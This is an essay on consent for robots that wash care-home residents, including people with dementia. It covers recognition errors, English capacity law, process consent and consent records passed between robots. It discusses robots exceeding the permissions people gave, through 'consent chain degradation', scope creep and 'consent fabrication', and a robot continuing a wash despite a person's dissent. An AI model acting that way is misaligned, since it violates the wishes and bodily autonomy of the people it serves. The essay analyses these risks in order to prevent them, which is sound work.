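Adding a second check causes more false refusals. If the first check rejects 3% of the 90 daily yeses, about three people a day have to repeat themselves. If the second rejects another 5% of the rest, the total rises to about seven a day. The second check is worth the extra repetition when the robot is washing someone's genitals, but probably not when it is wiping the hand of a woman who can easily pull it away.

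The figure of seven contacts depends heavily on the two checks making errors independently. Suppose that 5% of refusals happen while a loud television is on, and that both checks use the same microphone. Their average error rates are still 2% and 10%, but both now make many of their errors while the television is on.

| | Refusals a year | First check wrongly accepts | Second check also wrongly accepts |
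|---|---|---|---|
| Television on | 183 | 55 (30%) | 44 (80% of the 55) |
| Television off | 3,467 | 18 (0.5%) | 1 (6% of the 18) |
| Total | 3,650 | 73 | 45 |

The second check now prevents 28 unconsented contacts a year, compared with 66 in the simple calculation. It would prevent none if it failed every time the first check did.

Asking the same question again through the same microphone is a weak second check. Two pieces of software can also share a weakness if their developers trained them on similar data. When Shankar and colleagues turned people's preferences into rules for a robot, they had one company's model check the work of another company's model. This helps with faults in the models but not with a noisy room, where pressing a switch is a better check. If someone's spoken "yes" is unreliable, their nod may be too, so the second check might have to come from a carer who knows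 them.

The errors may also fall mostly on one person. Suppose the ten daily refusals come from ten residents, one each. If the robot recognises every refusal from nine of them but mistakes 20% of the tenth's for consent, the average error rate is still 2%. All 73 unconsented contacts in a year then happen to the tenth resident, more than one a week, and she is probably the one who finds it hardest to complain. Nguyen and colleagues advise checking the speakers who are hardest to recognise separately, because some changes that made no difference overall made recognition worse for severely affected speakers. A care home should ask for the error rate for each resident, and if the robot can't reliably recognise someone's "no", it shouldn't wash that person without a carer there.

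### When to proceed, ask again, call someone or leave it

The robot should need much stronger evidence for a yes than for a no. If one sensor detects a probable yes and another a possible no, the robot should treat the answer as a no, however likely the software rates the yes.

| What the robot has | What it does |
|---|---|
| A clear yes from the right person, given after the question, with no sign against it | Proceeds slowly |
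| Silence, "mm-hm", a joke, a hint, or signals that disagree | Asks once more, in fewer words and with another way to answer |
| A second unclear answer, signs of pain or distress, or doubt about her capacity | Stays back and calls a carer who knows her |
| A no, or no carer available to settle the doubt | Leaves the task undone and tells staff |

A robot should require two matching signals of consent, unlikely to both be wrong, before any contact that is intimate, forceful or hard for the person to escape. One signal is enough for other contact.

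Suppose the robot asks Mrs Evans about her neck and shoulders while the tap is running, and the software reports "okay" with high confidence. But the voice detector finds no speech from her side of the bed, so the robot treats her answer as silence. It turns off the tap, shows her a card with YES and NO, and asks, "Neck and shoulders?" She points to YES and leans forward, and the robot brings the cloth up slowly. If she had pointed to YES but pulled the blanket up to her chin, the robot would have called Ana and left Mrs Evans's neck unwashed until Ana could come.

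## People who may be unable to decide for themselves

Mrs Evans can point to YES and mean it, but Mr Rees, who lives down the corridor from her, has moderate dementia and says yes to almost anything he is asked in a friendly voice. When the robot offers to wash his arms, he says "Yes, lovely." A few seconds after the cloth touches his left forearm, he pulls his arm away. Even if the robot recognises both signals correctly, they don't establish whether he understood what he was agreeing to, or what anyone may do next.

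### One decision at one time

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires staff to assume that a person has the capacity to decide until someone establishes otherwise. Staff must take all practicable steps to help the person decide before treating them as unable to, and an unwise decision doesn't prove that they are unable. If the person does lack capacity, anything staff do for them must be in their best interests, and staff must first consider whether they could achieve the same purpose in a way that restricts the person less.

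A person lacks capacity if he can't make a particular decision when he needs to make it because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, even a temporary one. To make the decision, he must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate his decision by any means. Retaining the information briefly is enough, so Mr Rees can validly agree to a wash that he will have forgotten by lunchtime.

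A man doesn't need to understand much to decide whether a robot may wash his forearm. The robot will wipe his arm with a wet cloth, he can say no, a person can do it instead, and his arm will stay sticky if nobody does it. He may well be able to decide this even if he couldn't decide whether to sell his house. Letting the robot wash his genitals or keep video of the wash involves more information, so he might be unable to decide about those even if he can decide about his arm.

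A care home shouldn't give its robot a single setting marked "lacks capacity", because a person's capacity to decide depends on the decision and can change from hour to hour. Staff also can't infer a lack of capacity merely from a person's age, appearance, diagnosis or behaviour.

The reason for a refusal sometimes matters. The Department of Health guide distinguishes unusual values from a misperception of reality, such as a patient's belief that his plainly gangrenous foot is healthy. If Mr Rees refuses because he dislikes machines, that is a preference like any other. If he thinks the robot is a burglar, he may be unable to weigh the information, but staff should try explaining again before concluding that he can't.

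### What changed in June 2026

The capacity test is still the same, but the Supreme Court has changed the related law on deprivation of liberty, which care homes could easily misread. Deprivation of liberty means confining someone so closely that the European Convention on Human Rights requires legal safeguards. Under the 2014 *Cheshire West* decision, this covered people who were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. If they lacked capacity to decide about their care arrangements, they couldn't consent to the confinement either.

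In *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), seven justices of the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled the Cheshire West judgment on deprivation of liberty. Courts and staff must now consider factors including the type, duration and effects of the restrictions. A person who lacks capacity may also give "valid consent" to confinement if he has a basic awareness of his living arrangements and can communicate whether he is happy with them. Three charities that intervened in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*.

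This new, easier test applies to confinement, not touch. The justices treated "valid consent" as a concept from European case law, separate from capacity in domestic law. If Mr Rees is content to live behind a locked front door, that may now count as consent to living there, but his smile isn't legal consent to being washed.

Some of the reasoning is still useful for robots. Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026) explain in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* that a person can give tacit consent to staying in a care home only if he has had a realistic opportunity to object. A resident who lies still while a robot washes him has had no realistic opportunity to object if nobody has worked out how he shows that he objects. The justices also held that nobody should infer valid consent where there is serious doubt, and this would be a sensible rule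 for touch too.

In *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty*, the Department of Health and Social Care (2026) told staff that compliance doesn't automatically mean consent. It lists pushing staff away during care as a possible sign that a person objects to confinement. If Mr Rees keeps pushing the robot away, the manager may therefore have to consider his confinement as well as his washing, and should refer him to the local authority if it is unclear whether he objects to being confined.

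The law in this area is unsettled. Parliament passed a replacement for the current liberty safeguards in 2019, but no government has brought it into force, according to Browne Jacobson's *Liberty Protection Safeguards 2026 consultation announced*. Some of the replacement's clauses already appear in the published text of the Act, which can mislead readers. The Act's main code of practice dates from 2007, and Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated* advises professionals to depart from it where later cases have superseded it. According to the same website's *AGNI resources*, on 8 September 2026 the government answered a parliamentary committee's questions about the ruling, and the committee then sent more.

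### Support instead of substitution

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else, and obliges governments to give them the support they need to use it. "Legal capacity" here means the right to make decisions that the law respects, not the mental ability that the English test measures. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention argued that governments should replace decisions in a person's best interests with supported decision-making. It said that if nobody can find out what the person wants after significant efforts, others should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences. The United Kingdom has ratified the convention but hasn't made it part of domestic law.

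Under the English Act, if Mr Rees lacks capacity, staff must weigh his pulling away along with his health, his past wishes and his family's views. Under the committee's approach, his pulling away nearly decides the matter, unless the rest of his life suggests that he wants something else. That exception is hard to apply when, for example, a man who bathed every day for seventy years now screams at running water. His lifelong will conflicts with his present preference, and the person interpreting them can easily favour whichever is more convenient.

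When a person refuses a routine wash, the two approaches should make the robot behave almost the same way, because under both it stops and fetches someone. They differ when respecting the refusal would do serious harm.

### What relatives, attorneys and carers can authorise

Mr Rees's daughter can consent on his behalf only while he lacks capacity for the decision, and only if he appointed her under a lasting power of attorney for personal welfare or a court made her his deputy with power over such decisions. Otherwise her signature on the robot's consent form has no legal effect. Staff must still consult her if it is practicable and appropriate, particularly about what he used to want.

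| Person | What they can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Relative with no formal role | Tell staff about his wishes and habits, and challenge their decision | Consent or refuse for him |
| Attorney for personal welfare | Agree to the robot's wash or refuse it, in his best interests, if he lacks capacity for that decision | Overrule him while he has capacity |
| Attorney for property only | Make decisions about his money | Decide who or what washes him |
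| Welfare deputy | Make the decisions that the court has given them | Go beyond those powers |
| Care worker | Wash him on a reasonable belief that he lacks capacity and that it is in his best interests | Go against a valid decision by a welfare attorney or deputy |

Most decisions about washing fall to care workers. A judgment reported in Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Protection case update April 2026* (2026) confirms that appointing a welfare deputy will usually not be in a person's best interests, though there is no presumption against it. Under section 5 of the Act, a carer who washes someone without capacity is protected from liability as if that person had been able to consent and had consented. The official notes to the Act give battery as an example of the liability this covers, but the protection doesn't extend to negligence.

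Section 5 requires the carer to take reasonable steps to find out whether the person lacks capacity, and to hold the necessary beliefs when doing the act. If Ana is beside Mr Rees when he pulls away, she can reconsider. If she started the robot and left, she doesn't know that he is protesting, so it is hard to see how she could reasonably believe that the wash was still in his best interests, and the robot can't hold that belief for her. No court seems to have decided how section 5 applies to a robot, so a carer should stay in the room whenever a robot touches someone who may lack capacity.

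Staff must also look beyond hygiene when deciding what is in his best interests. They must assess whether and when he is likely to regain capacity, encourage him to take part, and take account of his past and present wishes, his beliefs and his values. Suppose he wrote five years ago, "I never want a machine washing me." The Act's rules on binding advance decisions are about refusing treatment, so the note may not bind staff over a wash, but they have to consider it and would need a strong reason to go against it.

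#### Restraint

Restraining someone means using or threatening force to do something they resist, or restricting their movement whether or not they resist. A robot that closes its gripper round Mr Rees's wrist to keep it still therefore restrains him even if he lies quietly. Examples in the official notes on restraint include seat belts and sedatives.

Section 5 protects a carer who restrains someone only if two more conditions hold. The carer must reasonably believe that the restraint is necessary to prevent harm to the person, and the restraint must be proportionate to how likely and how serious that harm is. Both conditions were still in force, unchanged, in August 2026. A scheduled bath or greasy hair isn't enough to meet them. The same limits apply to an attorney who restrains someone or authorises another person to do it, so the daughter's agreement to the wash doesn't let anyone hold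 her father down for it.

### Learning a person's yes and no

Whatever the law allows, the robot still has to interpret Mr Rees's behaviour. The most useful method is "process consent", which comes from dementia research. Dewing published a full account of it in 2007 and outlines it in *Process Consent and Research with Older Persons Living with Dementia* (2008). The researcher keeps asking three questions: how do I know that this person is consenting, what do they appreciate about it, and how would they show reluctance or objection?

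Dewing's method has five parts, and most of them transfer to a wash.

1. **Background.** Staff find out how Mr Rees looks and behaves when he is comfortable. He might hum when he is content and rub his thumb when he is uneasy. His family can give permission to approach him, but Dewing stresses that this isn't consent on his behalf.
2. **Basis for consent.** Staff establish whether he has legal capacity for the decision and, if he hasn't, which choices he can still make. A low score on a memory test is a reason to adapt the approach, not to leave him out.
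3. **Initial consent.** Someone explains the wash in a form he can use. Dewing let people handle the video camera that the study would use. Mr Rees could hold the cloth and touch the robot's hand while it is switched off.
4. **Continuing consent.** Staff check again on every occasion and during it, and someone who knows him can confirm their reading.
5. **Feedback and support.** Staff pass on any concerns, with his agreement where possible, and help him settle back into his day.

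This rests on a relational view of autonomy, which holds that people's ability to run their own lives depends partly on the people around them. Dewing argues that capacity is often stronger within a caring relationship. Mr Rees may understand the question when Ana sits beside him but not when a stranger asks it. A robot that replaces Ana at the bedside could therefore make him less able to decide about the robot. If it instead takes over her laundry and gives her ten more minutes with him, it could make him more able to decide.

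Evidence for process consent is encouraging but limited. *A processural consent methodology with people diagnosed with dementia* reports that eight people consistently conveyed that they wanted to take part, however severe their memory problems, but all eight could communicate in words. In *Actively involving people with dementia in qualitative research*, McKeown, Clarke and colleagues (2010) suggest using process consent for all clinical interventions. None of this shows how often carers using it misread someone.

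Care also differs from research because a care home must still wash people who can't make even small choices, whereas Dewing accepts that a researcher may have to leave them out of a study.

Staff, rather than the robot, should learn what a person's behaviour means, because this takes skill in interpreting people. They can then give the robot a list of the person's signs of dissent, and the robot stops if it detects any of them. Humming doesn't give the robot permission to start, since the person may just be enjoying the radio.

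### Why people resist being washed

When someone with dementia turns away, stiffens, clamps their jaw or hits out during care, clinicians call it resistance to care or rejection of care. This is common. *Rejection of Care in Hospitalized Persons Living With Dementia* (Shaw, Ward and colleagues, 2021) reports on 88 care encounters between 16 patients and 53 nursing staff in one American hospital. The patients rejected care in 48.9% of them.

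People who need the most touching seem to refuse it most. In *What are the factors associated with people with advanced dementia refusing assistance*, Backhouse, Killett and colleagues (2022) asked carers about 130 people with advanced dementia in the UK. They scored refusals from 1 to 13, and each extra point on the measure of independence in daily activities was associated with a refusal score about 0.11 points lower. The study looked at one moment in time, so it can't show whether dependence causes refusals. But a home that buys a washing robot for its most dependent residents should expect many refusals.

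A person may refuse care because of their condition or surroundings. They may be in pain, hungry, depressed or hallucinating, or may not recognise the carer or understand what the carer is trying to do. Carers can also provoke refusals by rushing, not listening, pressing on when someone is unsure, or using elderspeak, the baby talk that many people use with older adults. In the American hospital, staff used elderspeak in 96.6% of encounters and for 28.7% of the time they spent talking to patients.

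Designers can keep elderspeak out of a robot's script, and a robot doesn't have to hurry. But a man who sometimes fails to recognise his daughter is unlikely to recognise a machine invented after his lasting memories formed, or to guess what it is about to do with his arm.

#### What reduces refusals

In *How Can We Improve Personal Care Interactions to Reduce Care Refusals*, Backhouse, Killett and colleagues (2025) combined 71 sources with 15 interviews to work out why some approaches succeed. They concluded that people accept care mainly when they trust the carer and feel safe. Having some control, feeling connected to the carer, working together, being comfortable and finding the care manageable all contribute to this, and short, clear instructions also help. The evidence is uneven, though. Backhouse and colleagues rated only six sources high for rigour, and only four were specifically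 about showering or bathing.

Trials of gentler bathing give more direct support. *Bathing Without a Battle*, an American training video from 2003, teaches staff to plan each bath around the person and to use methods such as the towel bath. *Clean, Pleasant, Governed* (Morris, McCloskey and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial with 240 nursing home residents, in which training staff in these methods significantly reduced residents' agitation and aggression.

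Morris and colleagues nevertheless criticise the video for treating being clean as non-negotiable and refusals as problems to overcome, so that a resident can influence how the bath happens but not whether it does. A robot's designer could use the same research to make refusing less likely without making the wash any more welcome. Warming the cloth removes a reason to refuse. Playing Mr Rees his favourite song so that he doesn't notice the cloth is more doubtful, even though Backhouse and colleagues found that engaging people in something unrelated to the care can help them accept it. Music is fine if he knows that the wash is happening and the robot still stops when he pulls away. Developers shouldn't treat a fall in refusals as success until they know whether the robot has removed reasons to refuse or kept people from noticing the wash.

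Knowing the person matters more than any single technique. *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals* (Backhouse, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 12 care assistants and 20 family carers, whose strategies all relied on knowing the person. One resident needs to wash his own face first, and another will accept any care after a cup of tea. A robot can act on these preferences, but somebody has to discover them first.

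### What robot trials have done about refusal

There seems to be no published trial in which a robot washed or dressed people with dementia. The experiments on robot touch described earlier used students, healthy older adults, other volunteers or mannequins. The best-known robots in dementia care are companions such as Paro, a robotic seal that people hold and stroke. We can learn little about washing from trials of Paro, because the person does most of the touching and can usually leave the seal alone. Staff can still put it in someone's lap without asking, however.

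One of the 71 sources that Backhouse and colleagues reviewed in 2025 concerned a social robot designed for people with dementia who have difficulties at mealtimes. The listed participants were six professional caregivers who gave interviews and 14 caregivers who answered a survey, so the evaluation did not record whether people with dementia accepted or refused the robot.

Morris and colleagues report that other researchers have criticised the human bathing trials for failing to protect residents' privacy and obtain their informed consent to the research. The training video shows real residents resisting their baths. A robot bathing trial would probably film people too, so each participant should be able to refuse the study, the camera or a particular wash separately. The researchers should also report everyone who pushed the robot away. If they exclude these people and report that 90% of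 the rest accepted the robot, the result will be useless to a care home.

### Whether a robot should ever continue against dissent

Suppose Mr Rees lacks capacity, has soiled himself, has broken skin on his hip and pushes the robot away. There is a serious argument that the robot should sometimes carry on. If nobody cleans him, he may suffer soreness, infection and a loss of dignity, all of which *Reducing refusals of care through improved personal care interactions* lists among the results of not giving care. He may have no objection to being clean. *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia* points out that people with dementia may say no because they don't understand the question or don't remember how things usually are.

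The law would let a carer use proportionate restraint here. A robot might restrain him more gently, because its force would have a fixed limit and it wouldn't get angry. Stopping halfway could also leave him wet, cold and facing a second attempt.

Human care is also an imperfect standard for comparison. Northcott, Featherstone and Mwale (2025), in *The use of restrictive practice in the care of people*, draw on 225 days of observation on nine English hospital wards and report that every person with dementia on those wards experienced hidden, unrecorded restraint. A rule that robots must always stop could leave a tired carer to struggle with the person unobserved.

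The case against letting the robot continue is that Mr Rees can need a wash without needing a robot to give it. Even if he must be clean within the hour, a person he knows can try first, and staff have to consider that less restrictive option. He may also be objecting to the robot rather than to the wash, in which case taking the robot away solves the problem.

Continuing when someone resists may not even prevent the harm. *Two-Hourly Repositioning for Prevention of Pressure Ulcers in the Elderly* examines care records from residents' last week of life, which include notes such as "pushing staff hands away" and "screams when woken to be repositioned". Among residents with such behaviour, about 41% of those whom staff had restrained had a pressure ulcer, compared with about 35% of the others. These records are a good reason not to assume that overriding someone protects them, although they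 can't show that restraint or turning did no good, because the frailest people may have been restrained and turned more often.

Proportionality also has to be judged during the struggle. A carer who sees that the person is terrified can decide that washing their hip isn't worth the distress. No robot has been shown to be capable of that judgement, and a wrong software setting would repeat the mistake in every home that uses it. The Department of Health guide allows staff to continue in some cases when a person loses capacity during a procedure, but warns them not to use this "as an excuse to ignore distress".

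People also disagree about whether Mr Rees's past or present wishes should count for more. If he has always been fastidious, a carer can argue that he would be mortified to be left dirty. Dewing warns that giving more weight to the past self treats the person with dementia as inferior. The Act requires staff to consider both past and present wishes but does not rank them.

For any robot available in 2026, the case against continuing a wash when the person dissents is stronger than the case for it. The robot should stop washing even if others have concluded that the person lacks capacity or that the wash is in their best interests. It may still finish a movement that keeps the person from falling or gets them to a safe position, because that protects them and doesn't complete the wash.

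The difficult exception is a man who lives alone with a robot and resists its care while sitting in his own faeces, with no carer within two hours. If the robot stops, he could be left like that for more than two hours, so a nurse watching by video might reasonably want it to go on. But whoever installed the robot could have foreseen this. Someone who regularly resists care shouldn't have a robot as their only help, and an organisation that hasn't arranged for anyone to come can't easily argue that force was necessary.

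### Whether a robot may assess capacity

A robot could help with capacity assessments. It is present at every wash, can ask the question in the same words each day, and could record that Mr Rees follows explanations at ten in the morning but not at six in the evening. Staff could then choose a better time to ask him, which is one of the practicable steps the Act requires. Carers also judge capacity informally many times a day, often in a hurry, and a robot that isn't rushed may do no worse.

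If the robot wrongly finds that Mr Rees lacks capacity, his refusal loses much of its legal force. A robot that misrecognises slurred speech could mistake a speech problem for poor understanding, so the residents whose speech it recognises least accurately would lose the most protection. Asking him to repeat an explanation isn't a sufficient test, because a person can repeat information without being able to weigh it. The Act also requires the person providing the care to take reasonable steps, and accepting a score without thinking about it doesn't meet that duty.

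A robot may therefore treat doubt about a person's capacity as a reason to question a yes, but it should never use that doubt to discount a no. If Mr Rees says yes but seems confused, the robot should wait and call Ana, but if he says no and seems just as confused, it should accept his answer.

### When the cause isn't dementia

Delirium is sudden confusion, often caused by infection, surgery or drugs, and it can come and go within hours. Staff have to consider whether someone is likely to regain capacity, so they usually postpone anything that can wait. The robot should report a sudden change, because delirium needs medical attention. If the woman who had the hip operation consented on Monday to a week of washes and is delirious on Wednesday, her earlier agreement is good evidence of what she wants, but she can't withdraw it in the usual way, so any sign of dissent should stop the wash.

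Staff can learn even less from a person's silence when the person is sedated. Kelly and colleagues note that sedatives matter legally if they can suppress objections. Staff should ask before giving a sedative, rather than after it has made the person drowsy, and should never give one so that a robot can work undisturbed. If a resident usually resists the robot, it shouldn't wash him while he is sedated for another reason.

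After a brain injury, a person may explain a decision fluently but be unable to use that reasoning when they have to decide. Someone impulsive may agree to everything and regret it seconds later. An interview can miss this, so staff should watch what the person does during a real wash. They should also repeat the assessment as the person recovers, because an earlier result may no longer be accurate.

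Adults with a learning disability are presumed to have capacity, like anyone else. Many have always communicated in their own way, and a supporter who knows them well can explain what a particular sound or gesture means. Photographs, a visit to see the robot and a practice touch on the sleeve may be enough to help someone make their own decision. A person who has spent years doing as they were told may agree too easily, so staff should check that the person can refuse the robot before relying on their consent.

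An unconscious person can't agree or object to being touched, so carers must rely on the person's best interests and whatever they know of the person's wishes. Because the person also can't show that something hurts, carers have a strong reason to do the washing themselves rather than have a robot do it.

### Mr Rees pulls his arm away

When Mr Rees pulls back, the robot stops wiping, moves its arm out of reach and says, "I've stopped." It can do this without assessing his capacity, because he is withdrawing consent if he has capacity and dissenting if he lacks it. Ana, who has stayed in the room, takes over.

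Ana first looks for a cause. The cloth has gone cold, and his forearm is bruised where a nurse took blood. The Department of Health guide notes that an apparent objection may be a cry of pain. Ana asks, "Was that sore?" and he nods. She warms the cloth and lets him hold it. Then she tells him that the robot could wipe the rest of his arm, she could do it, or they could leave it, and asks what he would like.

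"That can do it," he says, pointing at the robot. He covers the bruise with his hand. "Not there."

He has understood the choice, weighed the soreness and set a limit, so Ana has no reason to think he lacks capacity for this decision, whatever his memory scores. The robot asks him once more, washes the rest of his arm and avoids the bruise.

The next morning he again says "Yes, lovely" and pulls away. This time there is no sore place, and he tells Ana that the men have come for the furniture. She explains twice, using the cloth, but he can't connect it with washing. She now reasonably believes that he lacks capacity for this decision at this moment. His "yes" was assent at most. He washed last night, his skin is sound and waiting will do him no harm, so she sends the robot out. When she tries again after breakfast, he takes the cloth and washes his own arms.

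On the third morning he has soiled himself, the skin on his hip has broken, and he fights off the robot, which leaves. Ana fetches the carer he likes best, gives him a few minutes, covers him with warm towels and offers him the cloth. If he still resists and the nurse judges that waiting would probably make the wound worse, two carers may hold him briefly and clean only the skin at risk, leaving his face and hair for later.

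After three refusals in three days, a nurse should check Mr Rees for pain, infection and depression, and staff should ask his daughter what has changed before the manager schedules a fourth attempt. If he accepts Ana's help every day but keeps pushing the robot away, staff should take the robot out of his care plan.

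## Recording consent and passing it on

If staff remove robot washing from Mr Rees's care plan on Thursday, a robot with a day-old copy of the plan may still come to wash him on Friday. A carer who missed the change might remember how he reacted last time, but a robot has only the stored record. That record has to show what each person has agreed to or refused, and when each decision stops applying.

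### What to store

Mehmet Haklidir's *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a format for recording consent with six fields: the person who consented, the actions they authorised, the places or body regions, the start and end times, the exclusions, and whether the consent may be passed on. The last field is "no" unless someone deliberately changes it.

The six fields are a good start, but a consent record needs more. In one of Haklidir's examples, a factory worker agrees to share a workspace with one robot, and a second robot then changes the layout without telling him. The software is meant to detect that he never agreed to the second robot, but the format has no field for which robots he agreed to. It also lacks fields for the purpose, for continuing conditions such as "only if Ana's here", and for how the person answered. Haklidir warns of "consent fabrication",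 where a chain of robots relies on a consent that one of them only inferred. Other robots can't detect this unless the record shows where the consent came from.

Here is a record of the answer Mrs Evans gave about her neck and shoulders. The first six fields come from Haklidir, and the rest cover what those six leave out.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person | Mrs Evans |
| Actions | Wipe with a warm cloth, then dry |
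| Body area | Neck and shoulders, down to the collarbones |
| Valid | Tuesday, 9.10 until the end of this bath, 9.50 at the latest |
| Exclusions | Don't hold her head |
| May be passed on | No |
| Who may touch her | This robot, with its present software and no remote operator |
| Purpose | Washing only, no collection of training data |
| Conditions | Water stays warm |
| How she agreed | Pointed to YES after the question and leaned forward |
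| Status | Active |

Refusals should also be recorded, and shared more widely than permissions. A refusal should reach every robot that might touch the person, whatever the sharing field contains. Otherwise, if Mrs Evans tells one robot not to wash her feet and another robot finishes the bath, she will have to refuse twice.

### Passing consent from robot to robot

Haklidir describes a patient who agrees that a robot nurse may help with "daily care". The robot nurse delegates medicine delivery to a pharmacy robot, which then delegates giving the medicine to a bedside robot. By then hours may have passed, and the bedside robot has no information about the original conversation. Each handover looks reasonable, but the patient agreed only to general help and ends up with a robot putting pills in their mouth. Haklidir calls this loss of detail and validity "consent chain degradation".

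To detect it, the proposed software logs every handover, including which robot passed on what, to which robot and when. It then measures "scope creep":

scope creep = 1 − (permissions the person actually gave ÷ all permissions the last robot thinks it has)

Suppose Mrs Evans agreed to 19 contacts, but after two handovers the robot's list has 20. The extra one is washing her breasts. Scope creep, the share of listed permissions she didn't give, is 1 − 19/20, or 0.05. This looks negligible because the measure treats all permissions as equal. For touch, any result above zero should block the extra contact until she has answered a question about it.

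### The risk score, step by step

Haklidir also proposes a score for deciding when to ask the person again. It adds up four quantities, each between 0 and 1, after multiplying them by weights that total 1. This is the calculation for the bedside robot giving the patient oral medication:

| Quantity | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| How hard the action is to undo | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.240 |
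| Time since consent | 3 hours of a maximum 8 = 0.375 | 0.2 | 0.075 |
| Length of the chain | 3 links of a maximum 5 = 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.120 |
| Vagueness of "daily care" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.060 |
| Total | | | 0.495 |

The threshold is 0.45, so the system asks the patient again. Moving a pillow scores only 0.215 and goes ahead.

But if the medicine arrives with no delay, the score falls to 0.42 and the robot may proceed. The score crosses the threshold after a delay of 1.2 hours, because 0.2 × 1.2/8 adds the missing 0.03, although nothing about the patient's wishes changes at that point. The result also depends on settings that a hospital could reasonably choose differently. If consent could last up to 24 hours instead of eight, the three-hour delay would add 0.025 and the total would be 0.445, just low enough to pass. With the original eight hours but weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3, the total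 would be 0.4425, which also passes.

Nobody has calibrated these weights or the threshold, and Haklidir presents the numbers as an illustration. Haklidir suggests starting with the judgement of regulators, clinicians and operators, then adjusting the weights according to how people respond when robots ask them again. Those adjustments could improve the numbers but wouldn't fix the problem with adding them up. Time contributes at most 0.2, so moving the pillow after the full eight hours would score only 0.34 and still pass. Expired consent has to block the action regardless of the total score.

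In the medication example, the patient agreed to daily care, and the system's first check shows that giving medicine is not an authorised action. That alone means the robot should ask, whether the score is 0.495 or 0.42. A care home could still use a score to prompt extra questions, as long as the robot always asks the questions that the record requires, even when the score is low.

### Fresh consent for vulnerable people

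Haklidir classes physical contact with a vulnerable person as irreversible, alongside a surgical incision, and requires new, direct human consent each time, however low the score. Almost everyone a care robot washes is vulnerable in some sense, so this rule would apply to nearly every case of touch.

The instinct behind the rule is sensible because nobody can undo an unwanted touch, but applied literally, the rule would abolish standing consent. By her tenth bath, the woman recovering from a hip operation has chosen not to be asked separately about her shoulders, yet the robot would have to ask again because someone had classed her as vulnerable. The paper also doesn't define "vulnerable", explain what happens when the person can't give valid consent, as on Mr Rees's second morning, or make an exception for catching someone who falls.

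A narrower rule would keep most of the protection. Whenever a contact passes to a robot or an operator that the person hasn't agreed to, the new one has to ask for consent, and no score or staff setting can waive this requirement. A robot the person already knows can rely on the standing consent they gave it, with the usual check at the start of each session.

### When consent runs out

Consent to a single wash should end when the wash does, even if the record allows more time. If the robot leaves to recharge and returns an hour later, it should ask again. Standing consent needs regular review, perhaps every four weeks, because people who forget they gave it are unlikely to cancel it.

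Some events should end consent sooner. An operation, a new injury or a sudden change in the person's mental state can make an old answer unreliable, as can a software update that changes how the robot moves, grips or recognises refusals. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will help because it requires a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to collect evidence of modifications. The robot can compare its current version with the one in the consent record. A security patch that doesn't affect contact needn't trigger new questions, but the robot should ask by default unless the manufacturer has shown that the patch doesn't affect contact.

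Withdrawing consent is harder when several robots hold copies of the record. Haklidir's framework doesn't yet model withdrawal, and the paper describes getting a halt signal through a chain of robots in time as an open engineering problem. For contact that hasn't started, a simpler arrangement is one live record that each robot checks immediately before touching anyone. If the network is down, the robot treats consent as missing and asks the person.

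### A different robot, or a person at the controls

Surgeons have faced a similar problem with substitutes. In *Perna v. Pirozzi*, a 1983 New Jersey case, Mr Perna asked for Dr Pirozzi, who had treated him before. The consent form named Pirozzi as the surgeon, with unnamed "assistants", but two colleagues whom Perna had never consulted operated instead. According to a later judgment on LSU's law site, a substitute doctor who operates without consent commits battery, even with good intentions. The judgment also quotes the American Medical Association's position that the patient should be able to accept or refuse the substitution.

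The rule has limits. In *Starozytnyk v. Reich* (2005), another New Jersey case, the agreed surgeon did operate, but the patient had wrongly believed that a particular vascular surgeon would assist. He had no proof that the substitution injured him, and his claim failed. A vague form can also leave it unclear whom the patient agreed to. According to LexPlug's summary of *Grabowski v. Quigley*, another American case, the patient's form authorised his surgeon "et al", and the court left a jury to decide whom that covered. A care home's form that authorised "the robot and associated systems" would be just as unclear.

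These cases are American and concern surgery, and English guidance is more relaxed about who carries out a procedure, as its rule on students shows. The cases are still a useful guide to which changes a person is likely to care about. Replacing a robot with an identical one resembles replacing an assistant, so it may not invalidate consent in law. But asking takes only one sentence, and the person may have noticed that the other robot is rougher.

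A remote operator is a much bigger change. If the robot gets stuck halfway through her bath and a technician in another city takes over its arm and camera, a stranger is washing her and can see her undressed. The robot should first cover her and say, "I can't finish this on my own. A technician called Tom could control my arm and would see you through my camera. Shall I let him, or call Ana?" If she has already agreed to remote operators, the record should show which tasks they may do and whether the camera may be on. If a different operator takes over on the next shift, the robot should introduce them too, unless she has said she doesn't mind who it is.

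### The privacy cost of good records

A thorough consent record can reveal intimate details, such as that someone is incontinent, refuses male carers or panics when anything touches her neck. A later robot needs the instruction to avoid her neck, but not an account of the assault that made her afraid. Staff should store the instruction without the reason unless she wants them to know it, and each robot should receive only the entries for its own tasks.

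People seem to want control over these details even after they have agreed to share data in general. In *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven showed 200 people videos of a coaching session in which a robot had access to the client's activity tracker. The data suggested that the client had exercised and, after a date, had sex. In two of the four videos, the robot first asked whether it could share everything, nothing or selected items. Viewers rated its handling of privacy significantly higher in those videos and trusted it more. Explaining what it had learned, without offering a choice, made no significant difference.

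The participants only imagined being the client. The four videos also covered only half of the possible combinations of robot behaviour, so the effect of control isn't fully separated from the effects of the other behaviours. The finding still supports letting Mrs Evans review her record and choose what the night staff or her daughter can see. A relative shouldn't get access just because she helped set up the robot.

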